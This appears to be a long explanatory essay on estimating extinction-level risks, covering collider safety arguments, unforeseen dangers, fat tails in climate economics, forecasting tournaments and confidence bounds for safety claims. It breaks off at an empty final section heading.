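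Risk estimates for airliners have proved much more accurate than the Shuttle managers' estimate, probably largely because airlines fly so often. Parts fail in service without causing a crash, so engineers can check their figures against these failures and correct them. Ord and colleagues recommend the same test for larger risks. If a model also predicts smaller and more common disasters, people can check whether those occur at the predicted rate. This may help with pandemics, because laboratory accidents are fairly common, but it can't help with a danger that either destroys the world or does nothing at all.

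### Three in a million

The first such danger scientists studied seriously was that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through all of it. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

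In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Compton reportedly told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster were more than about three in a million, and that "calculation proved the figures slightly less". If this is accurate, it may be the earliest case of someone setting a numerical limit on the risk of human extinction and announcing that the risk was below it.

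But nobody seems to have found a calculation that gives such a number. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, looked for one in the 1946 Los Alamos report on the problem by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, and found no estimate of the probability and nothing from which to derive one. He also consulted Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe thought the figure was far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

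Bethe had said much the same in public. When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces an interview in which Bethe says that Compton never saw the calculations. Bethe also thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he apparently never corrected her. The figure has also been retold inaccurately. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the original.

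Bethe was right that the bomb would not ignite the air, but he could not have been certain of it in 1945. In the formula, "simply impossible" means that P(X | A) is zero, which still leaves the second term. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so scientists could not yet rule ignition out. The 1946 study estimated the fusion rate from the size of the nuclei and found that the hot air would always lose energy faster than fusion supplied it. Later experiments showed that fusion was less likely than the study had assumed.

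The argument therefore got a number wrong, but in the safe direction, because it used a pessimistic value for an unknown quantity. Pessimistic values make an argument less likely to fail, but they don't help if the model leaves something out. The 1946 study mentioned a remote possibility that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work on the subject.

### The collider and the Moon

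In 1999 a similar fear arose about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory that smashes atomic nuclei together. Physicists had speculated about strangelets, small clumps of matter that contain a third kind of quark besides the two in ordinary matter. If the collider made a stable, negatively charged strangelet, the strangelet might absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole Earth into the same kind of matter.

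Brookhaven asked four physicists to report on the danger. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and that there was no reason to delay the collider. They also argued from experience that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. On their more cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below about one in 10,000. In the first version of their report, they called this "a comfortable margin of error".

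Kent later suggested how they might have come to say this. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e^(−10,000), or practically zero. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster, which sounds extremely reassuring, but it is hardly any evidence against a risk of one in 10,000. If the collider had that smaller chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would have been one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−1), or 37 percent.

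After Kent's criticism, the four physicists removed the reassuring phrases and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. In the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they admitted that, on worst-case assumptions, no wholly satisfactory and wholly empirical limit on the risk exists, but they still thought the theoretical case compelling. Kent reports that in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

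A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, had a stricter bound. A dangerous strangelet made by a cosmic ray might be moving too fast to stop inside the Moon. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) also discusses this loophole. The CERN group therefore considered strangelets made in open space, which would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions that astronomers would see. From the number of exploding stars astronomers do see, the group put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. They said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but at two in a billion a year, the expected number of catastrophes over that period is one.

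Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this second argument. If each step has just a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance that the argument is flawed is about 0.3 percent. Even if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were only one in a million per year, the second term would be three in a billion, which is more than the bound.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that the safety argument had ignored observation selection effects, and they produced a corrected bound. Ord and colleagues present the omission as a proven flaw that experts had overlooked in an important safety argument. If Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence, the original argument needed no such correction and the correction was the mistake, so able people got the reasoning wrong in either case.

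The published version of Kent's own critique mistakenly doubled the most cautious of the Brookhaven bounds. He corrected the figure only in 2015, after a reader asked about it. The error did not change his conclusions, which shows again that some kinds of flaw weaken an argument much more than others.

### Can more arguments remove the doubt?

Some doubt always remains, but Ord and colleagues think further arguments can reduce it a good deal. If two independent arguments rule out a catastrophe, it can happen only if both fail, which is less likely than the failure of either one.

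They find a good example in the safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which began running in 2008. The fear this time was that the collider would make a small black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. In 2003 a CERN group answered that any black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process nobody had observed. The next year a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

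The result was a 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which has three layers:

- Several different physical theories imply that small black holes decay almost immediately.
- If they don't decay, then those made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth unless they quickly lost their electric charge. The Earth has survived, so a dangerous black hole would have to be unable to decay but able to shed its charge, and this combination seems unlikely.
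- If black holes can do this after all, then in some versions of the theory they grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. In the versions where they grow quickly, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each layer had a one in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But independence is as hard to establish for arguments as Butler and Finelli found it to be for computer programs. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a single mistake undermines all three layers, adding more layers like them cannot bring the argument doubt below one in 1,000. Kent made this point about RHIC, where the evidence from the Moon and stars itself relied on theoretical assumptions and might fail if the theory did.

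Repeated checks can all miss the same mistake, as they did with the LHC. In 2007 one of the collider's magnets exploded during a test. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet, said engineers had overlooked a simple balance of forces in the design and again in four separate reviews. If each review had an independent 90 percent chance of catching the mistake, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times, so it is far more likely that the reviewers shared a blind spot.

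Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real. They think such methods could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude, but they offer no data to support this. Recruiting the red team would also be hard. Johnson notes that about half of the world's particle physicists use CERN for their research, and that all five members of the LHC's safety group came from CERN's theory division. A CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion".

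### How small would the risk have to be?

Ord and colleagues then apply the formula to the LHC. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster, and therefore the second term of the formula, must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the argument doubt is one in 10,000, which they consider generous, then P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, must be below 0.15 percent. They say that nobody has much idea what this probability is, and that it would be too bold to assume it is that low without a substantial argument.

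This seems too strong. Ord and colleagues set the same quantity at one in 1,000 in their own opening example, which would pass. There is also reason to expect a low value for the LHC, because even if the safety paper is flawed, a disaster would require the machine to make a black hole that is stable, stays in the Earth and grows quickly. But Ord and colleagues are right that the decision depends on this number and that the safety reports did not estimate it.

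Kent would set a much stricter limit. British guidance on radioactive waste called for efforts to reduce the yearly risk of a serious accident to below one in a million, even if the accident would kill only about five people. Allowing the same number of expected deaths in a world of six billion people gives a yearly limit of about one in 10¹⁵ for the destruction of the Earth. Kent gets one in 10²² when he counts future generations. With an argument doubt of one in 10,000, meeting even the looser limit would require P(X | not A) below one in 100 billion. It is hard to imagine what could justify so much confidence that catastrophe would not occur if the argument were wrong.

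Kent thinks it is defeatist to object that such limits are impossibly utopian and would halt most human activity. He argues that further theory and some cautious preliminary experiments could have lowered the RHIC bounds a great deal. But he concedes that if a policy proved impossible to apply consistently, people would have to reconsider it.

A more extreme version of the objection is that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so the method seems to forbid dropping pencils. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause such a disaster. *Not* dropping it therefore seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. For an agent with a risk limit, some of the remaining doubt therefore counts towards the total probability of catastrophe even though no available act would be expected to reduce it.

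Colliders are different, because physicists can describe how one might destroy the Earth, and leaving it switched off would prevent that. But this difference matters less as the probabilities shrink. Kent allows that basic research might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this may not be small compared with one in 10¹⁵. If the risk from the collider is already that low, leaving it switched off is no longer obviously the cautious choice.

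## Can an estimate cover dangers nobody has foreseen?

Anyone who calculates a risk has to decide what could go wrong. Suppose the agent that must keep the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic below one in a million lists three possible causes. It puts an escape from a laboratory at 3 in 10 million, a terrorist attack at 2 in 10 million and a leak from a state weapons programme at 1 in 10 million. If these don't overlap, they add up to 6 in 10 million, which is below the limit. But a pandemic from an unforeseen cause would also count against the limit. So even if all three figures are right, their sum is only a lower bound on the total risk. The total is below the limit only if the causes missing from the list add less than 4 in 10 million.

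*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those known to God alone. No list can include anything from the last group. This matters less in medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug will harm the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. For advanced AI, the subject of the paper, Carpenter and colleagues think nobody can list every possible harm, let alone give each one a probability.

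### The probability of "something else"

The obvious remedy is to add "something else" to the list of dangers and give it a probability. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. It makes the list complete by definition, but leaves open what that probability should be.

Dividing belief evenly doesn't help. Suppose the agent learns that an engineered pandemic has begun and treats the four lines as equally likely explanations. "Something else" then gets 25 percent. If the agent had split laboratory escapes into infected staff, escaped animals and leaking waste, there would be six lines and "something else" would get 17 percent, even though the world would be the same.

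Evidence doesn't settle the number either. A doctor might think a patient has flu (60 percent), food poisoning (30 percent) or something else (10 percent). A blood test then gives an odd result that occurs in 10 percent of flu patients and 2 percent of food poisoning patients. To update, the doctor also needs the probability of this result if the patient has something else. If that is 1 percent, the probability of something else falls to about 1.5 percent. If it is 90 percent, the probability rises to 58 percent. The doctor has no definite value to use, because "something else" includes both illnesses that make the result likely and illnesses that make it unlikely.

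The doctor can still say that flu is now ten times as likely as food poisoning, because that comparison doesn't depend on the catch-all. Such comparisons are often enough for choosing between explanations, but not for checking a risk limit, which applies to the total risk.

The agent also can't set the probability of the catch-all, "something else", to zero. When somebody thinks of a new danger, its probability has to come out of the catch-all, and Bayes's rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero. The agent therefore has to give the catch-all some probability above zero, but Bayes's rule doesn't determine how much.

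### When the unseen can be measured

In one situation, people can estimate the probability of something new from data alone. The method is named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The number of observations whose kind appears exactly once in the record, divided by the total number of observations, estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet.

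Suppose a safety office has 200 reports of laboratory accidents. Ninety are needle injuries, 60 are spills, 30 are torn gloves and ten are failed air filters. The other ten each have a cause that appears nowhere else in the files. The Good-Turing estimate is 10/200, so there is about a 5 percent chance that the next accident will have a new cause.

You can see why this works by taking one report out of the files and checking whether its cause appears among the other 199. For ten of the 200 reports, it doesn't. So 5 percent of the reports would have surprised someone who had read all the others. If the next accident comes from the same mixture of causes as the earlier ones, the chance that it will be a surprise should also be about 5 percent.

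The estimate is coarse. With 200 reports, its smallest value above zero is one in 200, and if no cause appeared exactly once, it would be zero even though a new cause would still be possible. Showing that fewer than one accident in a million has a new cause would take millions of reports. The office also learns nothing from the estimate about how bad the new kind of accident will be.

For catastrophes that have never happened, there are no observations, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. A few observations are hardly better. The reactor accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima began with a stuck valve, a badly planned test and a tsunami. Each cause appears once, so the formula gives 3/3, a 100 percent chance that the next meltdown will start in some new way. That might be a useful warning to engineers, but it doesn't help estimate how likely a meltdown is.

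### Losses without a ceiling

People can foresee a danger without foreseeing how large it could be. The economist Martin Weitzman thought climate change was such a danger. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he took two standard probability curves for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. He adjusted both to give a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, but they still differ enormously in the probabilities they give for much higher warming.

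| Warming of at least | Thin-tailed curve (normal) | Fat-tailed curve (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 0.7 in a million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 0.3 in a billion | 0.8% |

Probabilities in a thin tail fall exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme, while those in a fat tail fall more slowly, in inverse proportion to a power of the outcome's size. If the limit were a one-in-a-million risk of 10°C of warming, the thin-tailed curve would put the risk within the limit and the fat-tailed curve would put it at 14,000 times the limit. Evidence about ordinary outcomes does little to show which curve is right.

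Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, had already argued that limited evidence tends to produce fat tails by itself. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and the assessor knows its centre but not its spread. If the assessor knew the spread too, an outcome six standard deviations below the centre would have a probability of about one in a billion. But the assessor has to estimate the spread from past observations, and the true spread might be larger than the estimate. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has a fat tail. After ten observations, an outcome six estimated standard deviations below the centre has a probability of about one in 15,000.

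Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let the value of an extra dollar be C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, someone who has lost half their consumption values an extra dollar four times as much as before, and someone who has lost 99 percent values it 10,000 times as much.

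Weitzman's uncertain quantity is y, the logarithm of C. As y falls, the value of a dollar grows exponentially, like e^(η|y|). The probability shrinks only like 1/|y|^(n+k), where n is the number of observations and k reflects how strongly the assessor initially doubted large spreads. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product increases without limit and the average value of a future dollar is infinite. Under the assumptions of this "dismal theorem", there is no upper bound on how much present consumption people should be willing to give up for one more sure unit of future consumption. Weitzman treats this amount as a stand-in for what it is worth paying to avoid catastrophe.

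The infinity, however, comes from levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive on. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, the product starts growing only once consumption is below about 0.7 percent of today's level, and it doesn't become large until consumption is less than a millionth of today's. Weitzman therefore adds a floor, below which civilization is dead, and ties it to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of that happening. If they value civilization at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is 1 percent of today's consumption, and if they value it at 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 percent.

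This removes the infinity, but Weitzman thinks the problem remains, because the answer now depends heavily on a floor that nobody knows how to set. Enough evidence will make the extreme outcomes negligible for any given floor, but however much evidence there is, a low enough floor will make them dominate again.

An agent with a risk limit is in a better position than Weitzman's society, because its catastrophe has a fixed definition and the limit counts every catastrophe alike, however severe. If the catastrophe is an outcome at least six estimated standard deviations below the centre, its probability falls from one in 15,000 after ten observations to about one in 60 million after a hundred, which would satisfy a limit of one in a million. But the calculation assumes that the underlying distribution is normal, and a hundred ordinary observations would hardly show whether it is.

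### Which assumptions do the work?

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, thought the theorem was a useful warning but that its assumptions were very strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he asks how far a builder should stay from an earthquake fault. Planning for the worst earthquake in a century might mean keeping 100 metres away. If planning for rarer and rarer earthquakes hardly changes that distance, the builder can safely ignore the extremes. The theorem describes a world in which the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, without levelling off.

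Nordhaus points out that this requires extreme poverty to be infinitely bad, which has absurd consequences. Society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid if there were any chance that it would reduce consumption to zero, even one in 10 to the power of a million. In practice, societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous.

The tail must also be fat enough for the average value of a future dollar to be infinite. In Nordhaus's simplified version, where consumption itself, not its logarithm, has the fat tail, this requires risk aversion to be at least one more than the exponent that sets how fast the tail falls. He estimated this exponent from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most of his estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists usually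 find.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the data contain no collapse of the whole world economy and so can't show how the tail behaves in one. Nordhaus's worst cases include wars and revolutions in single countries, which could still trade with other countries and receive aid from them. Carpenter and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "Lucretius problem", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

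Nordhaus also argued, from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, that a doubling of carbon dioxide can't cause more than about 12°C of warming, so the curve should stop there. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, a review of the dispute, Millner (2013) accepts that physics may limit how warm the planet can get by any given date. But limiting the temperature doesn't necessarily limit the harm. The usual formulas for climate damage imply that people would still be consuming something when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If consumption would instead fall to zero at some temperature the planet could reach, the calculation again gives an infinite result.

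Millner's discussion of where fat tails come from is relevant to the catch-all. Weitzman's assessor starts out ignorant of the spread and represents this with a prior that doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Maximum entropy, another respectable method for representing ignorance, gives a different prior, which leads to a thin tail. So two assessors with the same data, both claiming to know nothing beforehand, can disagree about whether the theorem applies.

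Other critics objected that an infinite price for the first unit doesn't justify paying without limit. Someone dying of thirst might give anything for a first sip of water, but not for a tenth bottle. Similarly, once people have saved a certain amount for the future, the price of saving more becomes finite. Millner replies that this holds only if they can be sure the savings will arrive. If the policy might fail, the price can become infinite again. This happens with any risk aversion above 1.5 if damage grows with the square of temperature and no policy thins the tail of a commonly used curve for warming. The only policy that could then count as best is to give up all present consumption.

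In Millner's view, the theorem does seem to fail if we deny that a catastrophe is infinitely bad. With other standard ways of valuing consumption, the price is finite even when the tail is fat. Society must then decide how bad a catastrophe would be, which Millner shows is also difficult. Even if no individual regards any outcome as infinitely bad, one way of adding up their preferences makes society treat catastrophes as if they were, because a tiny minority of very cautious people can dominate the total.

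The infinite price therefore reflects how Weitzman valued extreme poverty more than the risk itself. The two curves in the table still differ, and that is the more serious problem for a risk limit.

### Asking people for the total

If neither a list nor a sample can supply the missing probability, one could ask well-informed people how likely the catastrophe is from any cause. To answer, they have to allow for unforeseen dangers, at least implicitly.

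The largest attempt to do this for human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

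The median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these are about 8 in 10,000 and 1.3 in 10,000 a year. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred times a limit of one in a million. The two groups still disagreed by a factor of six after months of trying to persuade each other.

The two groups' records on other questions might show which to believe. By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI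 progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

Both groups had also been too hopeful about green technology, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than simply predicting no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

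The institute found that people who had made accurate short-term forecasts didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risk of extinction than people whose forecasts had been poor. The correlations were all close to zero.

This isn't very surprising, because short-term questions hardly test how well people estimate very small probabilities. Suppose one person gives an event a 1 percent chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. A common scoring rule squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so the first person's penalty is 0.0001 and the second's is practically zero. Answering 50 percent on a single question adds a penalty of 0.25, which is 2,500 times the difference between their penalties. A person could therefore be wrong by a factor of 10,000 about rare events and still rank near the top.

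More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also started a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about the future of AI roughly once a month. With such frequent questions, we will learn sooner who is good at predicting AI progress, but we will still have no more cases of extinction to check forecasts against.

### Writing disasters and pricing them

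Experts might judge a danger better if somebody described it in detail. The US Treasury already asks insurers to do something like this for terrorism. In one exercise, a car bomb goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres north-east. No such attack had happened, but the insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

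Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to do this routinely for AI. An agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate how likely it was and how much damage it would do. The agency would add the result to its running total, publish it and write the next story. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) has since urged the US government to run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks.

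The writers and the underwriters should be different people, because a vivid story can make a far-fetched event seem likely, and someone who didn't write it may find it easier to be sceptical. The model in *Dark Speculation* also shows how much skipping the exercise can lower a loss estimate. If a catastrophe happens once in 1,000 years and costs $50 billion, the average loss is $50 million a year. An analyst who writes no scenarios and has only a 20 percent chance of thinking of that catastrophe anyway will underestimate the yearly loss by $40 million on average.

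Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that problems would remain. Underwriters never see the imagined disasters happen, so they have no outcomes against which to correct their figures. Writers may keep producing variations on familiar stories, and an AI system with harmful aims might choose an attack because nobody had imagined it. People who have worked through hundreds of scenarios may also become overconfident and believe that little is left to imagine, while someone who had written none might assume that much remains. The model takes the unimagined part of the risk as given, and writing more scenarios does not show how large it is.

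The Good-Turing method could help a little. If several teams wrote scenarios separately and kept coming up with the same ones, the share that appeared only once would be small, and the next scenario would probably not be new. But this only estimates how likely the teams are to come up with a new scenario, and the chance of a danger that none of them foresaw could be much larger.

Every new scenario with a probability above zero raises the total for the list, unless it merely repeats part of an old one. The total falls only if underwriters lower an earlier figure or somebody acts on a scenario and makes it less likely. Writing scenarios can therefore give an agent with a risk limit reason to think that the limit has been broken, and can suggest ways to reduce the risk, but it can't establish that the limit holds.

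Carpenter and colleagues' rule is to keep writing scenarios as long as another round is worth more than the resources it takes, counting both the better estimates and any new ways to prevent harm. If people learn less and less from scenarios of the same type, they will eventually stop under this rule, at least for that type. But Carpenter and colleagues accept that if people and machines keep inventing new kinds of danger, the best policy might be to go on forever.

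## How confident must one be that the limit is met?

Since no list of dangers is complete, the agent with the pandemic limit can at most report a claim and a confidence, for instance that it is 99 percent sure the yearly risk is below one in a million. The claim means little without the confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, point out that the same evidence supports many such pairs, with lower confidence in stricter claims. An agent that may choose its own confidence can therefore claim to meet almost any limit by choosing a low enough confidence.

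Engineers have often set limits on the probability of failure without saying how confident one must be that a system meets them. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, sorts systems into levels, each with a range of failure probabilities, but Bishop and colleagues found nothing in it about how sure anyone must be that a system belongs in its level. The Sizewell B licensing had the same gap. When the regulators accepted one failure in 1,000 demands instead of one in 10,000, nobody made clear how confident the assessors were in the new figure, how confident the regulator had to be to approve it, or how far confidence in the old figure had fallen short.

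It was also unclear what to do with the remaining doubt. Someone who is 99 percent confident in a figure may treat it as true when calculating the risk from the whole plant, which leaves the other 1 percent out of the calculation. At one stage, the reasoning at Sizewell seems to have been that people were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, so one in 1,000 was cautious enough to count as certain. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is justified.

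### The worst case

Let y be the claimed limit and x the doubt, so that the assessor believes with probability 1 − x that the chance of failure is below y. Many different spreads of belief fit this statement. Each has its own average, which is the assessor's overall probability of failure. To find the highest possible average, we push the belief as far towards failure as the statement allows. The portion below y can go no higher than y, but the portion above y can go all the way to 1, which means certain failure. So

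P(failure) ≤ (1 − x)y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the pandemic agent, x is 0.01 and y is 0.000001. The bound is then

0.01 + 0.000001 − 0.00000001 ≈ 0.010001

or about 1 percent, which is 10,000 times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt, so a stricter claim would hardly lower it, just as a lower estimate did nothing about argument doubt. Since x and y play the same part in the formula, the overall figure can be below one in a million only if both of them are. Confidence of 99.99995 percent in a claim of one in two million would just be enough.

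The same formula applies to the question about Sizewell. To treat one in 1,000 as certain based on a claim of one in 10,000, an assessor would have to be 99.91 percent confident in the stricter claim, which is much more confidence than "reasonably confident" suggests.

Being 99.9999 percent confident means that about one in a million claims made with the same care would be false. But Bishop and colleagues note that experts find it hard to attach a confidence level to even one or two claims, and that they are very poor at judging the extreme ends of a probability curve. For advanced AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats even 95 percent as extremely difficult to reach.

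The bound is the highest probability consistent with what the agent has stated, which may be higher than the agent believes. Because the agent has stated nothing about how large the risk would be if the claim were false, the worst case treats a pandemic this year as certain if the limit fails. This may look absurd, since nobody thinks that. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), which extends the method, defends its most pessimistic results on the similar grounds that they show which unfavourable conclusions the evidence is too weak to exclude. An assessor who finds the bound too pessimistic has to add something to the statement and justify it.

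### Limiting the damage from a false claim

The most useful addition is a cap, c, on the risk if the claim is false. The bound then becomes (1 − x)y + xc. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, take a claim of one in a billion, 99 percent confidence and a cap of one in 1,000. This gives a bound of about one in 100,000, which is a thousand times lower than without the cap but still 10,000 times higher than the claimed risk.

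Rearranging the formula shows that, for the overall probability to stay at or below a limit L, the doubt can be at most (L − y)/(c − y). Suppose the claimed yearly risk from the pandemic agent is below one in 10 million, which leaves some room under its limit of one in a million. The confidence required then depends on the cap.

| Highest yearly risk if the claim is false | Confidence needed in the claim |
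|---|---|
| Certainty | 99.99991% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.991% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

On the credence reading, then, asking how confident the agent must be makes sense only if we also ask how wrong it might be. A careful person might reasonably be 91 percent confident, but has no hope of reaching the confidence in the first row.

The cap is hard to justify. Fifty years without an engineered pandemic support a cap no lower than about 6 percent, which is too high to help much and is itself doubtful. But doubt about the cap does less harm than doubt about the claim, because it matters only if the claim is also false. If the agent has a 1 percent doubt about its claim, a further doubt of one in 100,000 about the cap adds at most one in 10 million to the overall probability.

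Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, uses the term "backup claim" for a weaker claim that would still hold if the main one were wrong. For example, an engineer whose main claim is one in 10 million might add that, even if that figure is wrong, other facts still support one in 10,000. Backup claims would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see them, and Strigini thinks regulators are right to want them.

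Some arithmetic supports him. With 90 percent confidence in the main claim and no backup, the bound is 10 percent. Now add a backup claim of one in 10,000, and suppose that the assessor would be 99 percent confident of it even if the main claim were false. The bound is then

(0.9 × 0.0000001) + (0.1 × 0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.001

So a backup claim a thousand times weaker than the main one has cut the bound a hundredfold. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini likewise find in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (2025) that arguments for even modest levels of safety let people make stronger claims about a system's early use.

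But the backup has to hold despite whatever made the main claim false. If the main claim fails because somebody has found an easy way to make a dangerous germ, a backup that relies on such germs being hard to make will fail too. The 99 percent has to be the agent's confidence in the backup *after* learning that the main claim is false, and learning that should make the agent doubt much else that it believes.

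In industries with a long history, people could estimate both numbers from the record. The 2024 paper suggests that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have turned out wrong, and how badly. Strigini plans a report on airworthiness directives, which are orders from aviation authorities requiring airlines to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft already in service. He illustrates the calculation with invented figures. If 90 percent of newly certified airliner models had at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10 percent had a one in 100 chance, a passenger on a brand-new model would face a risk of about one in 1,000. Real airliners have done far better. Engineered pandemics have no comparable record of past claims to study.

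### A record without failures

A system that is certain to fail can't pass a single trial, so the worst case improves as soon as the system passes one. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the upper bound on the probability of failure is just over one in 100. After only 50 demands without a failure, it is about one in 1,750.

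The worst case is that the system fails on about 2 percent of demands. A much higher failure rate would probably have caused a failure within 50 demands, and a much lower one would add little to the overall probability of failure. In general, after n trials without failure, the doubt adds at most about x/(2.7n) to that probability, so a record ten times as long reduces this maximum about tenfold.

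Suppose the pandemic agent is 99 percent confident, before considering the historical record, that the risk is below one in 10 million. Fifty years without a pandemic lower its upper bound on the risk from 1 percent to about 73 in a million. Getting below one in a million would take about 4,100 pandemic-free years. An agent that started from ignorance would need about a million, so prior confidence shortens the wait enormously, but the wait is still too long to be useful. The agent must also not count the fifty years twice, once to form its prior confidence and again to increase it.

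This bound never falls below y, however long the record. After a billion successes, the assessor in the software example could still claim nothing better than one failure in 2,000 demands, because the calculation puts all the favourable belief exactly at y, the most pessimistic place for it. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would find this too cautious. The experts could add a second, stricter claim with its own confidence, but they would then have to put a number on the extreme end of their beliefs, which they do badly.

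### Possibly perfect

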